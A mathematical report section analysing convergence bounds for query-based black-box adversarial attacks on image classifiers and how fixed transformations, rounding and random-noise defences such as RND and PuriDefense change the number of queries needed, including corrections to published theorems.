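For a CIFAR-10 image, d = 3,072. Suppose L₀ = R = 1, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, so that the target gradient is a tenth as long as the steepest possible one. The two ratios are then 10 and 100, and T is about 5.8 × 10¹⁵ steps. Each step needs two queries because the image has changed since the previous step, so the total is about 1.2 × 10¹⁶ queries. At a thousand queries per second, that would take about 370,000 years. By comparison, the Bandits attack described earlier averaged 213 queries on an undefended CIFAR-10 classifier.

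Loosening the targets to ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.25 doesn't close the gap, because the bound is still 1.9 trillion steps. The bound also grows much too fast with image size. It is about 665,000 times larger for a 299-pixel colour image than for a CIFAR-10 image.

The proof relies on smaller steps than any real attack uses. At the best setting, the step size is η = εδ/(d³L₀⁴), or about 3 × 10⁻¹⁴. A typical step would change each colour value by at most about 2 × 10⁻¹², roughly one two-billionth of one level on the usual 255-step scale.

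An attacker couldn't compute this step size anyway without knowing L₀. Gasnikov and colleagues describe a recent method that sets the probe size, step size and number of directions from the values it observes, and loses only logarithmic factors. Its guarantee is for convex losses.

### Tightening the proof

Much of the d³ comes from loose estimates in the proof, including the bound on the Lipschitz constant L_μ. The argument above averages the lengths of random vectors, although these vectors point in all directions and largely cancel. If we instead measure the difference between two gradients along a fixed unit vector e, the average of |e·u|, about 0.8, replaces √d. This works for every e, so L_μ is at most 0.8L₀/μ, and the bound drops from order d³ to order d^2.5. For the CIFAR-10 example, that is about 8 × 10¹³ steps.

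This agrees with the known result for smoothing over a ball, where the probe is drawn uniformly from all points within distance γ. *Randomized gradient-free methods in convex optimization* (2022) gives √d L₀/γ for the Lipschitz constant of that smoothed gradient. A Gaussian probe has length about μ√d, and substituting γ = μ√d gives L₀/μ.

Symmetric differences save more queries. In Nesterov's example of f(x) = ‖x‖ at the origin, the loss rises by about μ√d whichever way the attacker probes. This rise makes the one-sided estimate very large but contains almost no information about direction, and a symmetric difference cancels it completely.

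The same happens to a lesser degree for any Lipschitz loss. Gasnikov and colleagues report that a symmetric difference along a random direction of fixed length reduces the average squared length of the estimate from order d² to order d. For Gaussian directions, a standard concentration inequality bounds this average by at most about 4dL₀². With both improvements, the derivation above gives a bound of order d^1.5, or about 10¹¹ steps in the CIFAR-10 example. This is about 50,000 times fewer steps than before and requires no new assumption about the loss.

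### Smooth and convex losses

The dimension matters less if the loss has no kinks. Suppose the gradient of f itself has a Lipschitz constant L₁, and let the probe become very small. The estimate is then (∇f·u)u, whose average squared length is (d + 2)‖∇f‖², by the calculation for a linear loss in the previous section. The noise now shrinks along with the gradient, instead of staying at its worst-case level, and one step gives

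E f(xₜ₊₁) ≤ f(xₜ) − η‖∇f(xₜ)‖² + ½η²L₁(d + 2)‖∇f(xₜ)‖².

With η = 1/((d + 2)L₁), each step lowers the loss by at least ‖∇f‖²/(2(d + 2)L₁) on average. The total fall is still at most L₀R, so the average squared gradient drops to δ within

T = 2(d + 2)L₁L₀R/δ

steps. For the CIFAR-10 example with L₁ = 1, this is about 615,000. Nesterov uses a more cautious step size and allows for a finite probe, which leads to about 2.5 million.

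These bounds are easy to misread because the papers define ε differently. Nesterov and *Recent Theoretical Advances in Non-Convex Optimization* (2020) both give O(d/ε²) steps, where ε limits the length of the gradient. Ghadimi and Lan (2013), in *Stochastic First- and Zeroth-order Methods for Nonconvex Stochastic Programming*, also give O(d/ε²), but their ε limits the squared length. In this report's notation, where δ limits the squared length, the first bound is of order d/δ and the second is of order d/δ², which is 100 times larger at δ = 0.01. Ghadimi and Lan need the extra factor because they allow for random noise in the function values, which doesn't fade as the gradient shrinks.

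The journal version also corrects a lemma that affects the probe size in the smooth case. The 2011 proof uses the average of ‖u‖⁴ where it needs the average of ‖u‖⁶. The 2011 version allows a probe size of order √δ/(dL₁), while the corrected lemma leads to √δ/(d^1.5L₁), the order *Recent Theoretical Advances* also gives. Leaving out constants, the probe size in the example falls from about 3 × 10⁻⁵ to 6 × 10⁻⁷. With a gradient of length 0.1, the smaller probe changes the loss by about 6 × 10⁻⁸, which would be lost to rounding in 32-bit arithmetic.

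A more direct argument recovers the original choice. The gradient of f_μ is the average gradient of f over the distribution of probe points, so the two gradients differ by at most L₁μ√d, which is much smaller than the lemma's bound.

Many image classifiers have kinks. A common building block, the rectified linear unit, outputs its input when positive and zero otherwise, so its slope jumps at zero. The margin loss adds more kinks wherever the runner-up class changes. Strictly speaking, L₁ is then infinite and the smooth bound doesn't apply. But when L₁ is finite, the smooth bound can be the lower one even if the curvature is steep. In the example, it stays below even the improved bound for losses with kinks as long as L₁ is under about 180,000.

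Convexity also helps because a short enough step against the gradient of a convex loss brings the attacker closer to the minimum. The proof can therefore track the distance to the minimum and doesn't need L_μ. It also guarantees a loss within ε of the lowest possible value, which is far more useful than guaranteeing a small gradient.

The table compares the bounds, where R is the distance from the starting point to the minimum. The last column omits constant factors and uses L₀ = L₁ = R = 1, d = 3,072, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.01.

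| Loss | Guarantee | Order of steps | Size in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convex, smooth, accelerated method | Loss within ε of the minimum | d√(L₁R²/ε) | 10⁴ |
| Convex, smooth | Loss within ε of the minimum | dL₁R²/ε | 3 × 10⁴ |
| Convex with kinks, symmetric differences | Loss within ε of the minimum | dL₀²R²/ε² | 3 × 10⁵ |
| Convex with kinks, one-sided differences | Loss within ε of the minimum | d²L₀²R²/ε² | 9 × 10⁸ |
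| Non-convex, smooth | Average squared gradient of f at most δ | dL₁L₀R/δ | 3 × 10⁵ |
| Non-convex with kinks, symmetric differences | Average squared gradient of f_μ at most δ | d^1.5 L₀⁵R/(εδ²) | 2 × 10¹⁰ |
| Non-convex with kinks, one-sided differences | Average squared gradient of f_μ at most δ | d³L₀⁵R/(εδ²) | 3 × 10¹⁵ |

*Finite Sample Convergence Rates of Zero-Order Stochastic Optimization Methods* (Duchi, Jordan and colleagues, 2012) found that using pairs of function values instead of gradients slows convergence by a factor of at most √d. This is consistent with the factor of d in the table, because the error in such problems falls with the square root of the number of steps, so offsetting a √d times larger error takes d times as many steps.

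### Can the dimension be removed?

For convex losses, the factor of d can't be removed in general. Gasnikov and colleagues cite a proof that, over a wide range of ε, any method using exact function values needs at least order d√(L₁R²/ε) queries on some smooth convex function. The accelerated method in the table matches this bound. Noisy scores have separate lower bounds. The factor of d falls to about √d if the minimum is close to the starting point in ℓ1 distance (the sum of the absolute changes), but the attacks covered here work within ℓ2 or ℓ∞ budgets.

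A lower bound of this kind applies to the hardest function in a class. A particular classifier may be much easier to attack, for instance if its loss curves in only a few directions. Suppose a fixed matrix H limits the curvature, so that a step s raises the loss above its straight-line approximation by at most ½sᵀHs. Let λ be the largest curvature in any direction and tr H the sum of the curvatures over d perpendicular directions. The average of (∇f·u)² uᵀHu is at most (tr H + 2λ)‖∇f‖², and the argument for smooth losses then gives

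T = 2(tr H + 2λ)L₀R/δ.

If the loss curves equally in every direction, tr H = dL₁ and this reduces to the earlier result. If its curvature is 1 along 50 directions and 0 along all the others, T is 10,400 instead of 615,000. In this second case, the ratio tr H/λ, which is one definition of the effective dimension, is 50.

Gasnikov and colleagues mention low effective dimension as a possible explanation for the success of MeZO, a method that fine-tunes language models using only function values. With around a billion parameters, needing a number of queries proportional to d should make the method impractical. They stress that the explanation is a hypothesis and doesn't follow from Nesterov and Spokoiny's theorem. A low effective dimension would also explain why attacks on large images are feasible, but someone has to measure the curvature of the classifier's loss to establish it.

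### An upper bound is not a forecast

Nesterov's experiments show that a method can converge much faster than its bound guarantees. In one test, on a convex function with kinks in 256 dimensions, the formula for one-sided differences gives 4.4 billion steps to get within L₀R/128 of the minimum, but the method took about 151,000.

The bounds also gave the wrong ranking of the methods. Nesterov compared one-sided differences with exact directional derivatives, which measure the slope along u without error from the probe. The bound for exact derivatives is about a thousand times smaller in this test, but the method using them took about 268,000 steps, 77% more than the one using one-sided differences. Nesterov called the good performance of finite differences unexpected and had no explanation for it. A defence can therefore raise an attacker's upper bound without raising the number of queries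 the attack needs.

The predicted factor of d for smooth losses matched the experiments better. On a smooth function designed to be hard for gradient methods, the random method consistently needed about 4d times as many steps as ordinary gradient descent. Nesterov attributes the 4 to the conservative step size. The linear dependence on dimension can therefore occur in practice, at least for a function chosen to be difficult.

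Attackers also stop much earlier than the theorem requires. Consider a linear loss with a slope of 1, a starting margin of 0.5 and an ℓ2 budget of 1. The attacker averages q one-sided estimates at the original CIFAR-10 image, then moves the full budget in the direction opposite the average. By the cosine formula from the previous section, the loss falls by about √(q/(q + 3,073)). The loss reaches zero when this drop equals 0.5, at about 1,024 directions. With L₀ = R = 1, as in the main example, the attack takes around 1,000 queries instead of 10¹⁶. The slope stays at 1 throughout, so the attack succeeds without getting near a flat point.

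### What happens at the edge of the budget

The derivation for non-convex losses has no projection, so its steps can move the image outside the budget. Qin and colleagues state their version of the bound for the projected update, but it can't be right as stated. On the linear loss above, a projected attack moves to the edge of the budget and stays near it. The squared gradient is 1 at every step, but the bound on its average falls towards zero as the number of steps grows.

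The unprojected theorem avoids this contradiction because it requires the loss to have a lowest value, which rules out a linear function on an unlimited space. For a projected attack, a suitable measure of progress is the distance that a step along the true gradient moves the image after projection, divided by the step size. This measure is zero at a constrained minimum, where the projection cancels the step. Nesterov's theorem for convex losses with kinks includes projection. Its argument about distances still works because projecting onto a convex region never moves the image farther from a minimum inside that region.

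The probes can also leave the permitted region. Gasnikov and colleagues note that Gaussian directions have no maximum length, so the theory requires f to be defined everywhere, or at least well beyond the working region. If the service clips colour values to the range from 0 to 1, the attacker measures the loss of the clipped image. Clipping can't increase the distance between two images, so the clipped loss has a Lipschitz constant no larger than L₀ and the d³ argument still applies. The argument for smooth losses is harder to apply, because clipping creates kinks at 0 and 1.

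### A flat loss can still be positive

The theorem guarantees a small gradient for the smoothed loss f_μ, but not for the original loss f. For example, if f(x) = |x|, the smoothed loss is flat at x = 0, while f has a slope of 1 or −1 everywhere except at 0, where it has a kink. Nesterov states that shrinking both the probe size and the step size can lead to a flat point of f itself, but gives no convergence rate. No general rate is possible for methods that only query points, because the nearly flat points of a loss with kinks can lie in regions too small to find reliably.

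The guarantee also bounds only an average over all steps and random draws, so the expected squared gradient is small at a randomly chosen step. The gradient at the last image may still be large, and an attacker who sees only scores can't easily check which images have small gradients.

More importantly, an attack succeeds when the margin loss is negative, and a small gradient doesn't imply that. The attacker may have reached a local minimum where the classifier still predicts the true class. The gradient may even be small enough at the original image, before the attack begins. Suppose a classifier has two classes and computes the true class's probability as p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), where z is the gap between the two logits. The margin loss is 2p − 1. If z changes by 2 per unit of distance in its steepest direction, the gradient of the loss has length 4p(1 − p), which is at most 1. At p = 0.975, the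 squared length is already below the target of 0.01, although the margin is 0.95. Measuring the loss in logits instead of probabilities would give a gradient of length 2 at the same image, because the margin would then be z.

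## What does a fixed transformation do to the speed of the attack?

In *PuriDefense*, Guo and colleagues argue that a fixed transformation can speed up the attack. They apply the d³ bound to the defended loss F(x) = f(m(x)), which multiplies the bound by L₀(m)⁵, where L₀(m) is the transformation's Lipschitz constant. If a transformation halves the distance between any two images, the bound shrinks by a factor of 32. They conclude that transformations that shrink the image space always make the attack converge faster.

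This doesn't follow, because much of the factor disappears once the targets ε and δ are measured on the same scale as the loss, and the theorem's constant is wrong for most transformations. A fixed transformation can speed an attack up or slow it down, depending on which changes to the image still affect the score.

### Where the fifth power comes from

Theorem 1 of *PuriDefense* covers a pool of purifiers. A single fixed purifier is the case where the pool's diversity D is zero, and the bound is then of order

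d³L₀(f)⁵L₀(m)⁵R / (εδ²).

The only fact the proof uses about the transformation is that L₀(F) is at most L₀(f)L₀(m). Substituting this product into the original bound gives the result. L₀ enters that bound five times: once through the largest possible fall in the loss, twice through the squared length of the gradient estimate, once through the Lipschitz constant of the smoothed gradient and once through the probe size.

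Like the original bound, the result is an upper bound on the number of steps needed, although Guo and colleagues call it a lower bound on the expected number of queries.

They also interpret the constant in two incompatible ways. They take a constant below 1 to mean a faster attack for handmade transformations, but warn that the same term brings a neural purifier's own vulnerabilities into the system. Yet a purifier with a constant of 2 makes the bound 32 times larger, which would mean a slower attack under the first interpretation.

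Their experiment did show the Square attack converging faster with some transformations in place, but the theorem doesn't apply to Square.

### Halving the loss

Suppose a service halves every score it returns, so the attacker sees f/2 instead of f. Then L₀ halves and the bound drops by a factor of 32. In the CIFAR-10 example from the previous section, the bound falls from 5.8 × 10¹⁵ steps to 1.8 × 10¹⁴.

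Each gradient estimate is half as long, but an attacker who doubles the step size visits exactly the same images and succeeds after the same number of queries. Attacks that use only signs or comparisons, such as ZO-signSGD and Square, need no adjustment.

The bound drops because ε and δ stay the same while the loss shrinks. In the example, the target gradient was a tenth as long as the steepest possible one, and now it is a fifth as long. The allowed smoothing error has also doubled relative to the largest possible fall in the loss. To keep the targets equally strict, ε has to be halved, and δ has to be quartered because it limits a squared slope. The bound then changes by a factor of

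(1/2)⁵ / [(1/2) × (1/4)²] = 1.

The step size given by Theorem 1 exactly doubles, as it should, when ε is halved, but it rises by a factor of 2.8 when ε is left unchanged. The same problem occurs in the other direction if a service reports percentages instead of fractions, which would multiply the uncorrected bound by 100⁵, or ten billion.

*Gradientless Descent* (Golovin, Karro and colleagues, 2019) analyses a random search that tries steps of several lengths and moves to the best image found. The search uses only the ranking of the losses, so applying any strictly increasing function to the loss changes neither the search nor its convergence guarantee.

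### Shrinking the image

Unlike halving the loss, reducing an image's contrast changes how far the attacker has to move. Let m multiply every pixel's distance from mid-grey by c, where c is less than 1. The attacker can reproduce an attack that starts from m(x) on the undefended classifier by making the probe 1/c times as large and the step size 1/c² times as large. This takes the same number of queries, but the final perturbation is 1/c times as long and may exceed the budget.

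Reducing the contrast can slow the attack even while the bound falls. With the linear loss from the previous section, which had a slope of 1, a starting margin of 0.5 and an ℓ2 budget of 1, the attacker needed about 1,024 random directions. If the contrast is reduced by 20% and the starting margin is still 0.5, the slope falls to 0.8. The gradient estimate then needs a cosine of 0.625 with the true gradient instead of 0.5, which takes about 1,970 directions by the cosine formula. The attack needs nearly twice as many queries, although the factor L₀(m)⁵ in the bound falls to 0.8⁵, or about a third.

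At half contrast, even the exact gradient would only just bring the margin to zero.

### A constant for each pixel is not a constant for the image

Guo and colleagues measure a Lipschitz constant for each output pixel and use the largest as the constant of the whole transformation. Their proof bounds the change in output pixel i by its constant times the change in input pixel i. This bound holds if each output pixel depends only on the matching input pixel, but blurs and purifiers also use the neighbouring pixels. In general, all d output pixels can respond to the same change, so the whole output can move up to √d times the distance calculated from the per-pixel constant.

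An extreme example is a map that sets every output pixel to the same weighted sum w·x, where the weight vector w has length 1. Each output pixel has a constant of 1. If the attacker moves the image a distance t along w, every output pixel changes by t, so the output image moves a distance t√d. One such map copies the value of a single pixel across the whole image. On CIFAR-10, √d is about 55, and the factor in the bound should be about 520 million instead of 1.

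The difference also matters for ordinary transformations. The table ignores image borders.

| Transformation | Largest per-pixel constant | Factor in Theorem 1 | Constant of the whole map | Corrected factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 3 mean filter | 1/3 | 1/243 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 × 3 median filter | 1 | 1 | 3 | 243 |
| Crop to a quarter of the area, then enlarge by copying pixels | 1 | 1 | 2 | 32 |

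The mean filter gives each of nine pixels a weight of 1/9, and the vector of these weights has length 1/3. However, brightening the whole image evenly brightens the output by the same amount, so the filter's Lipschitz constant is 1. With a median filter, one pixel can be the median of all nine windows that contain it. Changing that pixel then changes nine outputs by the same amount, so the output moves √9 = 3 times as far as the input. Cropping and enlarging turns each surviving pixel into four copies, which doubles the distance between images that differ only in those pixels.

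Guo and colleagues test Xu and colleagues' median filter with a window size of 3. Theorem 1 as stated gives no speed-up for that filter, and the corrected bound is larger than the original, so neither version explains a faster attack.

More generally, if a transformation leaves two different images unchanged, it preserves the distance between them, so its constant is at least 1. Mean and median filters do not change plain grey images, and an ideal purifier would not change any clean image. Few useful defences that keep the image the same size can therefore have a constant below 1, though contrast reduction does.

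Bit-depth reduction is outside the theorem altogether, because it has no finite Lipschitz constant.

### Removing directions

The chain rule shows more directly what a smooth transformation does to the attack:

∇F(x) = J(x)ᵀ ∇f(m(x)).

J is the Jacobian of the transformation, a table of how fast each output number changes with each input number. If the transformation discards some changes to the image, the loss has zero slope and zero curvature in those directions.

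For example, suppose the defender averages each 2 × 2 block of a CIFAR-10 image before classification. The loss then depends on 768 averages instead of 3,072 pixel values. The attacker still draws probes in all 3,072 dimensions, but only their components in the 768 directions that averaging preserves affect the score. These components form a 768-dimensional Gaussian probe, so without a budget, the attack makes exactly the same progress as one in 768 dimensions.

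A worked quadratic model puts numbers on this. Let the loss, measured from its minimum, be half the squared distance to the minimum in k surviving directions, and flat in the other d − k. With a very small probe and a step size of η, each step multiplies the average loss by

1 − 2η + η²(k + 2).

The best step size is 1/(k + 2), which makes this factor 1 − 1/(k + 2). The number of steps is then roughly proportional to k. The transformation also lengthens the final perturbation, because every step also moves the image in the d − k useless directions. The last column compares the typical length of the final perturbation with the distance the attacker needed to move in the useful directions.

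| Directions that matter | Step size | Steps to halve the loss | Relative length of the final perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,072 | 1/3,074 | 2,130 | 1.0 |
| 768 | 1/3,074 | 1,220 | 1.2 |
| 768 | 1/770 | 530 | 2.0 |

The attack becomes four times as fast only if the attacker takes larger steps, which double the length of the perturbation. This could make the attack fail under a tight ℓ2 budget. In AutoZOOM, the attacker avoids the waste by confining the perturbation to a smaller space from the start.

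*Zeroth-order Optimization with Weak Dimension Dependency* (Yue, Yang et al., 2023) proves a more general result for convex quadratics, in which the sum of the curvatures replaces d times the largest curvature. The previous section derived the same improvement for smooth losses that aren't convex.

*Learning Dynamics of Zeroth-Order Optimization* (2026) also uses this improvement, but notes that the effective dimension, which it calls the effective rank, takes a lot of computation to find. Yue and colleagues support their theory with two plots of rapidly falling curvatures on MNIST, but these are curvatures with respect to a model's weights. An attacker changes the image, so the relevant curvatures are those with respect to the pixels.

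### When a blur helps and when it hurts

A blur weakens many directions without removing them. In a model where the original loss has a curvature of 1 in every direction, a 3 × 3 mean filter reduces the sum of the curvatures from d to d/9. The factor of 1/9 is the square of the per-pixel constant, 1/3. On CIFAR-10, the sum falls from 3,072 to about 341, while the largest curvature stays at 1. The smooth-loss bound from the previous section drops from about 615,000 steps to 69,000.

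Golovin and colleagues have a similar result for random search. If the loss depends on only k directions, larger steps let the search progress at a rate set by k instead of d. The result still holds if the loss has a small remainder that depends on all d directions. With k = 768, equal curvatures and a loss 0.5 above its minimum, this remainder can't exceed about 0.00001, and a blur usually leaves much more.

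The blur also reduces the slope of the loss. A 3 × 3 mean filter reduces the gradient's typical length to a third if the gradient varies independently from pixel to pixel, but shortens it much less if neighbouring pixels have similar gradients.

The loss of slope matters most when the budget limits the attack. In the linear model with a margin of 0.5, if 2 × 2 averaging keeps half of the squared length of the gradient, the slope falls to 0.71 and the attacker needs about 3,073 directions instead of 1,024. A linear loss has no curvature, so removing directions does nothing to offset the loss of slope. A blur can therefore slow down an attack limited by its budget, even though it can speed up one limited by curvature.

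Sitawarin, Tramèr and Carlini (2022), in *Preprocessors Matter! Realistic Decision-Based Attacks on Machine Learning Systems*, provide evidence that fixed transformations can hinder attacks. They ran label-only attacks against an ImageNet classifier and measured the average size of the perturbations found, so a larger number means a less effective attack. These are their results for the untargeted HopSkipJump attack when the attacker ignores the transformation:

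| Transformation | Mean ℓ2 perturbation |
|---|---|
| None | 3.6 |
| Crop from 256 to 224 pixels | 4.2 |
| Resize from 1,024 to 224 pixels, keeping the nearest pixel | 16.5 |
| Resize from 1,024 to 224 pixels, bilinear | 25.5 |
| Rounding to 4 bits | 9.7 |
| JPEG, quality 60 | 9.2 |
| SwinIR, a learned denoiser | 24.4 |

Nearest-pixel resizing keeps about one pixel in 21. The quadratic model predicts a perturbation √21, or about 4.6, times as long, and the measured ratio is also 4.6. An attack that changed only the surviving pixels found examples at an average distance of 3.7, so almost all of the extra distance came from changes to pixels that the resizing discards. With bilinear resizing, the adversarial examples themselves were farther away, which accounts for part of the increase.

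Sitawarin and colleagues tuned the attacks for each transformation and found that running them longer didn't close the gap. Their experiments contradict the idea that compressing the image always helps the attacker, though they don't directly measure the speed of a score-based attack.

The waste depends on the distance measure. Under ℓ2, one limit covers the total change to the image, so changing pixels that the classifier ignores leaves less room to change the others. Under ℓ∞, each pixel has its own limit, so changing ignored pixels doesn't reduce how much the attack can change the rest.

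### Rounding turns a slope into a staircase

Bit-depth reduction mostly affects small probes. At 3 bits, the setting Guo, Rana and colleagues use, the levels are 1/7 apart, with seven thresholds between them. The score stays constant until at least one pixel crosses a threshold, and then it jumps.

Suppose the pixel values of a CIFAR-10 image are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the loss is linear, and the probe size μ is 0.001. A Gaussian probe moves each value by about 0.0008 on average. With seven thresholds, the chance that a value crosses one is about 7 × 0.0008, or 0.0056. About 17 of the image's 3,072 values therefore cross a threshold, and the other 3,055 have no effect on the score.

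The values that do cross move by 1/7, which is far more than the attacker moved them. On average the two errors cancel, since a small chance of a large jump gives the right mean change. The squared change doesn't average out. Without rounding, its mean is μ², or 0.000001. With rounding, it is

0.0056 × (1/7)² ≈ 0.000114.

This is 114 times as large. The changes in different pixels are uncorrelated, so the variance of the gradient estimate also rises about 114-fold. In general, if the levels are s apart, the factor is about 0.8s/μ, as long as the probe is small compared with s.

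When the attack uses 100 directions, rounding reduces the cosine between the estimated gradient and the gradient of the unrounded loss from 0.18 to about 0.017. Without rounding, a single direction would give about the same cosine.

More queries at the same image help only up to a point, because the same pixels are near a threshold every time. About 86 pixel values are within 0.002 of a threshold, and they supply most of the information. Even with unlimited directions, the cosine levels off at about 0.16. To learn about the other pixels, the attacker has to move the image or use a larger probe.

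| Rounding | Probe size μ | Values crossing a threshold, of 3,072 | Increase in variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 bits | 0.001 | 17 | 114-fold |
| 3 bits | 0.01 | 172 | 11-fold |
| 3 bits | 0.05 | 858 | 2.3-fold |
| 4 bits | 0.001 | 37 | 53-fold |
| 8 bits | 0.001 | 625 | 3.1-fold |

The last row matters even without a defence, because common image files already round colours to 8 bits. Sitawarin and colleagues point out that earlier black-box attacks did not account for this rounding.

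3-bit rounding would disrupt ZOO more, because ZOO changes one number at a time by only 0.0001. ZOO would measure a slope of exactly zero for all but about four of the 3,072 numbers. SignHunter and Square move pixels by up to the full budget, so rounding should disrupt them much less.

Pixel values in real images are unevenly spread. In a patch of clear sky, many pixels have nearly the same value and may all be close to a threshold or all far from one. A neural network's loss is also curved, so a larger probe reduces the rounding problem but increases the error from curvature.

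*Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018), the documentation of a software library for attacks and defences, describes JPEG's removal of fine detail as equivalent to selective blurring. But JPEG also rounds the detail it keeps, so here too the output changes in steps rather than smoothly in response to small probes.

### What a learned purifier adds

An ideal purifier would remove changes that make an image look unnatural and keep the rest, so it would reduce the number of directions much as resizing does. But a real purifier is a neural network, and some small changes to its input may cause large changes in its output, which the classifier may react to strongly.

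If the purifier doubles the slope of the loss in the linear model, the attacker needs a cosine of 0.25 instead of 0.5, which takes about 205 directions instead of 1,024. This makes the attack five times faster, but the bound rises 32-fold because a slope of 2 requires the Lipschitz constant to double.

Amplifying an arbitrary direction matters less. If the slope is spread evenly over 3,072 directions, it is 0.018 along any one of them. A purifier that adds a change 30 times as large along one such direction raises the total slope by about 14%, and the attacker still needs around 740 directions. The danger is greatest when the purifier's sensitive directions line up with the classifier's.

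A purifier can also make the loss more curved, because the curvature of F includes one contribution from the classifier, passed through the purifier, and another from the purifier itself. More curvature forces the attacker to take shorter steps, so the same purifier can make the loss both steeper and harder to follow. The purifier's Lipschitz constant alone doesn't determine which effect is larger.

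### Scores that point the wrong way

With an input transformation, the scores and the predicted label both come from the same image m(x), so following the gradient of F downhill brings the defended classifier closer to a mistake. A defence can break this link by changing the scores without changing the label.

The Gradient Confusion Defense of Javeri and colleagues uses a fixed rule to change the scores. It keeps the top label and limits the size of the change, but chooses the new scores so that their gradient points away from the gradient of the true loss. An attacker who lowers the reported loss may therefore be raising the true loss.

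Their analysis uses the d³L₀⁵ bound again. In their model, the defender returns the true scores for a fraction p of queries and altered scores for the rest. They recommend a small p because their bound on the true gradient grows without limit as p approaches zero. But an infinite upper bound doesn't show how slow the attack is. The misaligned gradient is a better argument for the defence.

The probe size μ limits how far the defence can misalign the gradient. The theorem assumes that the true and reported losses differ by at most ε at every image. The gradients of their smoothed versions then differ by at most 0.8ε/μ, by the averaging argument from the previous section. If the smoothed true loss has a slope of 1 and ε is 0.01, the defence can reverse the gradient only when μ is below about 0.008. With a larger probe, the reported gradient still has a positive inner product with the true one,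 so a short enough step against it lowers the smoothed true loss.

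## What does a random transformation do to the speed of the attack?

A random transformation can make gradient estimation hundreds of times slower. The attacker estimates the gradient by subtracting F(x) from F(x + μu) and dividing by μ. With a fixed transformation, F is the same function in both queries, but with a random one, the defender draws new random numbers for every query, so the two scores have unrelated errors. Dividing by μ magnifies these errors when the probe is small.

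Suppose an image's score varies with a standard deviation of 0.02 when the attacker sends the same image repeatedly, and a probe changes the true score by 0.001. The difference between two independent errors has a standard deviation of √2 × 0.02, or about 0.028, which is 28 times the change the attacker wants to measure. A smaller probe increases this ratio because it shrinks the true change but not the errors.

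The slowdown depends on drawing new noise for each query. If the defender drew a single noise pattern v and added it to every image, the loss would become f(x + νv), a fixed function of x. With a linear loss, the noise would shift both scores by the same amount and cancel in the difference.

### Counting the extra directions

The Random Noise Defense (RND) of Qin and colleagues gives the classifier x + νv instead of x, where the defender draws a new v for each query in the same way as the attacker draws u. This takes one extra line of code. The attacker's one-sided estimate becomes

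ĝ = [f(x + μu + νv₁) − f(x + νv₂)] / μ · u.

Take a linear loss f(x) = a·x + c whose gradient a has length 1, and write α for the noise ratio ν/μ. The measured slope along u is then

a·u + α a·(v₁ − v₂).

The first term is the true slope. The second is a Gaussian error with mean 0 and variance 2α². This error is independent of u, so the estimate still averages a, but it adds 2α²‖u‖² to the estimate's mean squared length, or 2α²d after averaging over u. For a single direction the mean squared length rises from d + 2 to d + 2 + 2α²d, and the argument used earlier for exact scores gives

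cosine ≈ √(q / (q + d + 1 + 2α²d)).

With a random transformation, the attacker needs about 1 + 2α² times as many directions to reach a given cosine. The factor is the same whether the attacker measures the starting image once or measures it again for each direction.

In one of their tests, Qin and colleagues use ν = 0.02 and μ = 0.001, so α is 20 and the factor is 801. With 100 directions on CIFAR-10, the cosine falls from 0.18 to about 0.006. In the earlier example with a margin of 0.5 and an ℓ2 budget of 1, the number of directions the attacker needs rises from 1,024 to about 820,000. If the noise and the probe are the same size, α is 1, the factor is 3 and the attacker needs about 3,070 directions. At α = 0.71, the attacker needs twice as many directions as without noise.

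A random transformation affects symmetric differences less, because the two probes are 2μ apart and the attacker divides the same error by twice the distance. The factor becomes 1 + α²/2, or 201 at α = 20. Although each direction takes two queries instead of roughly one, the symmetric form needs about half as many queries in total when the noise is large.

The steepness of the loss doesn't appear in these factors, since the probe and the noise both act through the same slope. More generally, if repeated scores for one image have a standard deviation of σ, the one-sided factor is

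1 + 2σ² / (μ²‖∇F‖²),

where ∇F is the gradient of the average defended loss. This covers any random transformation whose errors are independent of the probe, as long as the loss is close to linear over the probe. Noise added directly to the scores has a fixed σ, so it hinders the attacker most where the loss is flat.

In the linear model, fresh noise means the attacker needs more queries to estimate the gradient accurately, but it doesn't limit how accurate the estimate can become. Rounding, by contrast, limited the cosine on CIFAR-10 to about 0.16, however many directions the attacker tried at one image.

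### How much noise can the defender afford?

The ratio α depends on both μ, which the attacker chooses, and ν, which is all the defender can choose. Too much noise makes the classifier mislabel ordinary images. Qin and colleagues found that ν = 0.02 lowered clean accuracy from 96.6% to 93.6% on CIFAR-10 and from 74.9% to 73.0% on ImageNet. Guo and colleagues found that noise with a standard deviation of 0.041 lowered a CIFAR-10 classifier's clean accuracy from 94.8% to 77.1%.

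Fine-tuning can make the classifier tolerate more noise. Qin and colleagues fine-tuned theirs on images with added Gaussian noise, after which it labelled 92.4% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly at ν = 0.05. Raising ν from 0.02 to 0.05 multiplies the noise term by 6.25, because the term grows with the square of ν. With a probe of 0.001, the factor rises from 801 to 5,001.

Random noise can move an image farther than the attacker is allowed to. On CIFAR-10, noise with ν = 0.02 has a length of about 0.02 × √3,072, or 1.1, which exceeds the ℓ2 budget of 1. The label usually stays the same because the noise spreads over all 3,072 directions and moves the image by only about 0.02 along the gradient.

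Some certified defences also add Gaussian noise, but they classify many noisy copies of each image and take a majority vote. Qin and colleagues point out that this takes a lot of computation and can give the attacker a more accurate gradient. If the service returned the average score of 100 noisy copies, the noise variance would drop 100-fold and the factor of 801 would fall to 9. RND therefore classifies only one noisy copy per query.

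### The theorem for random noise

Theorem 1 of Qin and colleagues extends the d³ bound to the noisy estimator. For a loss with Lipschitz constant L₀, the bound on the number of steps is

T = 4d³L₀⁵R γ(α)² / (εδ²), with γ(α) = α + √2/2.

Relative to the bound without noise, where γ² is 1/2, noise contributes a factor of

(1 + √2α)² = 1 + 2√2α + 2α².

This is close to the linear model's 1 + 2α² when α is large. At α = 20 this factor is 858 and the linear model's is 801, but at α = 1 they are 5.8 and 3.

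*Supplementary Materials of Random Noise Defense against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Qin, Fan and colleagues, 2021) proves the bound by splitting the difference in scores into two parts. One is the effect of the probe with the noise held at v₁, which is at most L₀μ‖u‖. The other is the effect of replacing v₁ with v₂, which is at most L₀ν‖v₁ − v₂‖. Since v₁ − v₂ is typically √2 times as long as u, the second limit is about √2α times the first. Adding the two limits and squaring the sum gives the factor (1 + √2α)².

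The middle term, 2√2α, comes from multiplying the two parts. With a linear loss, this product averages to zero because the noise and the probe are independent. The proof instead bounds the product's absolute value. The resulting bound holds for any Lipschitz loss but is larger than necessary for a linear one.

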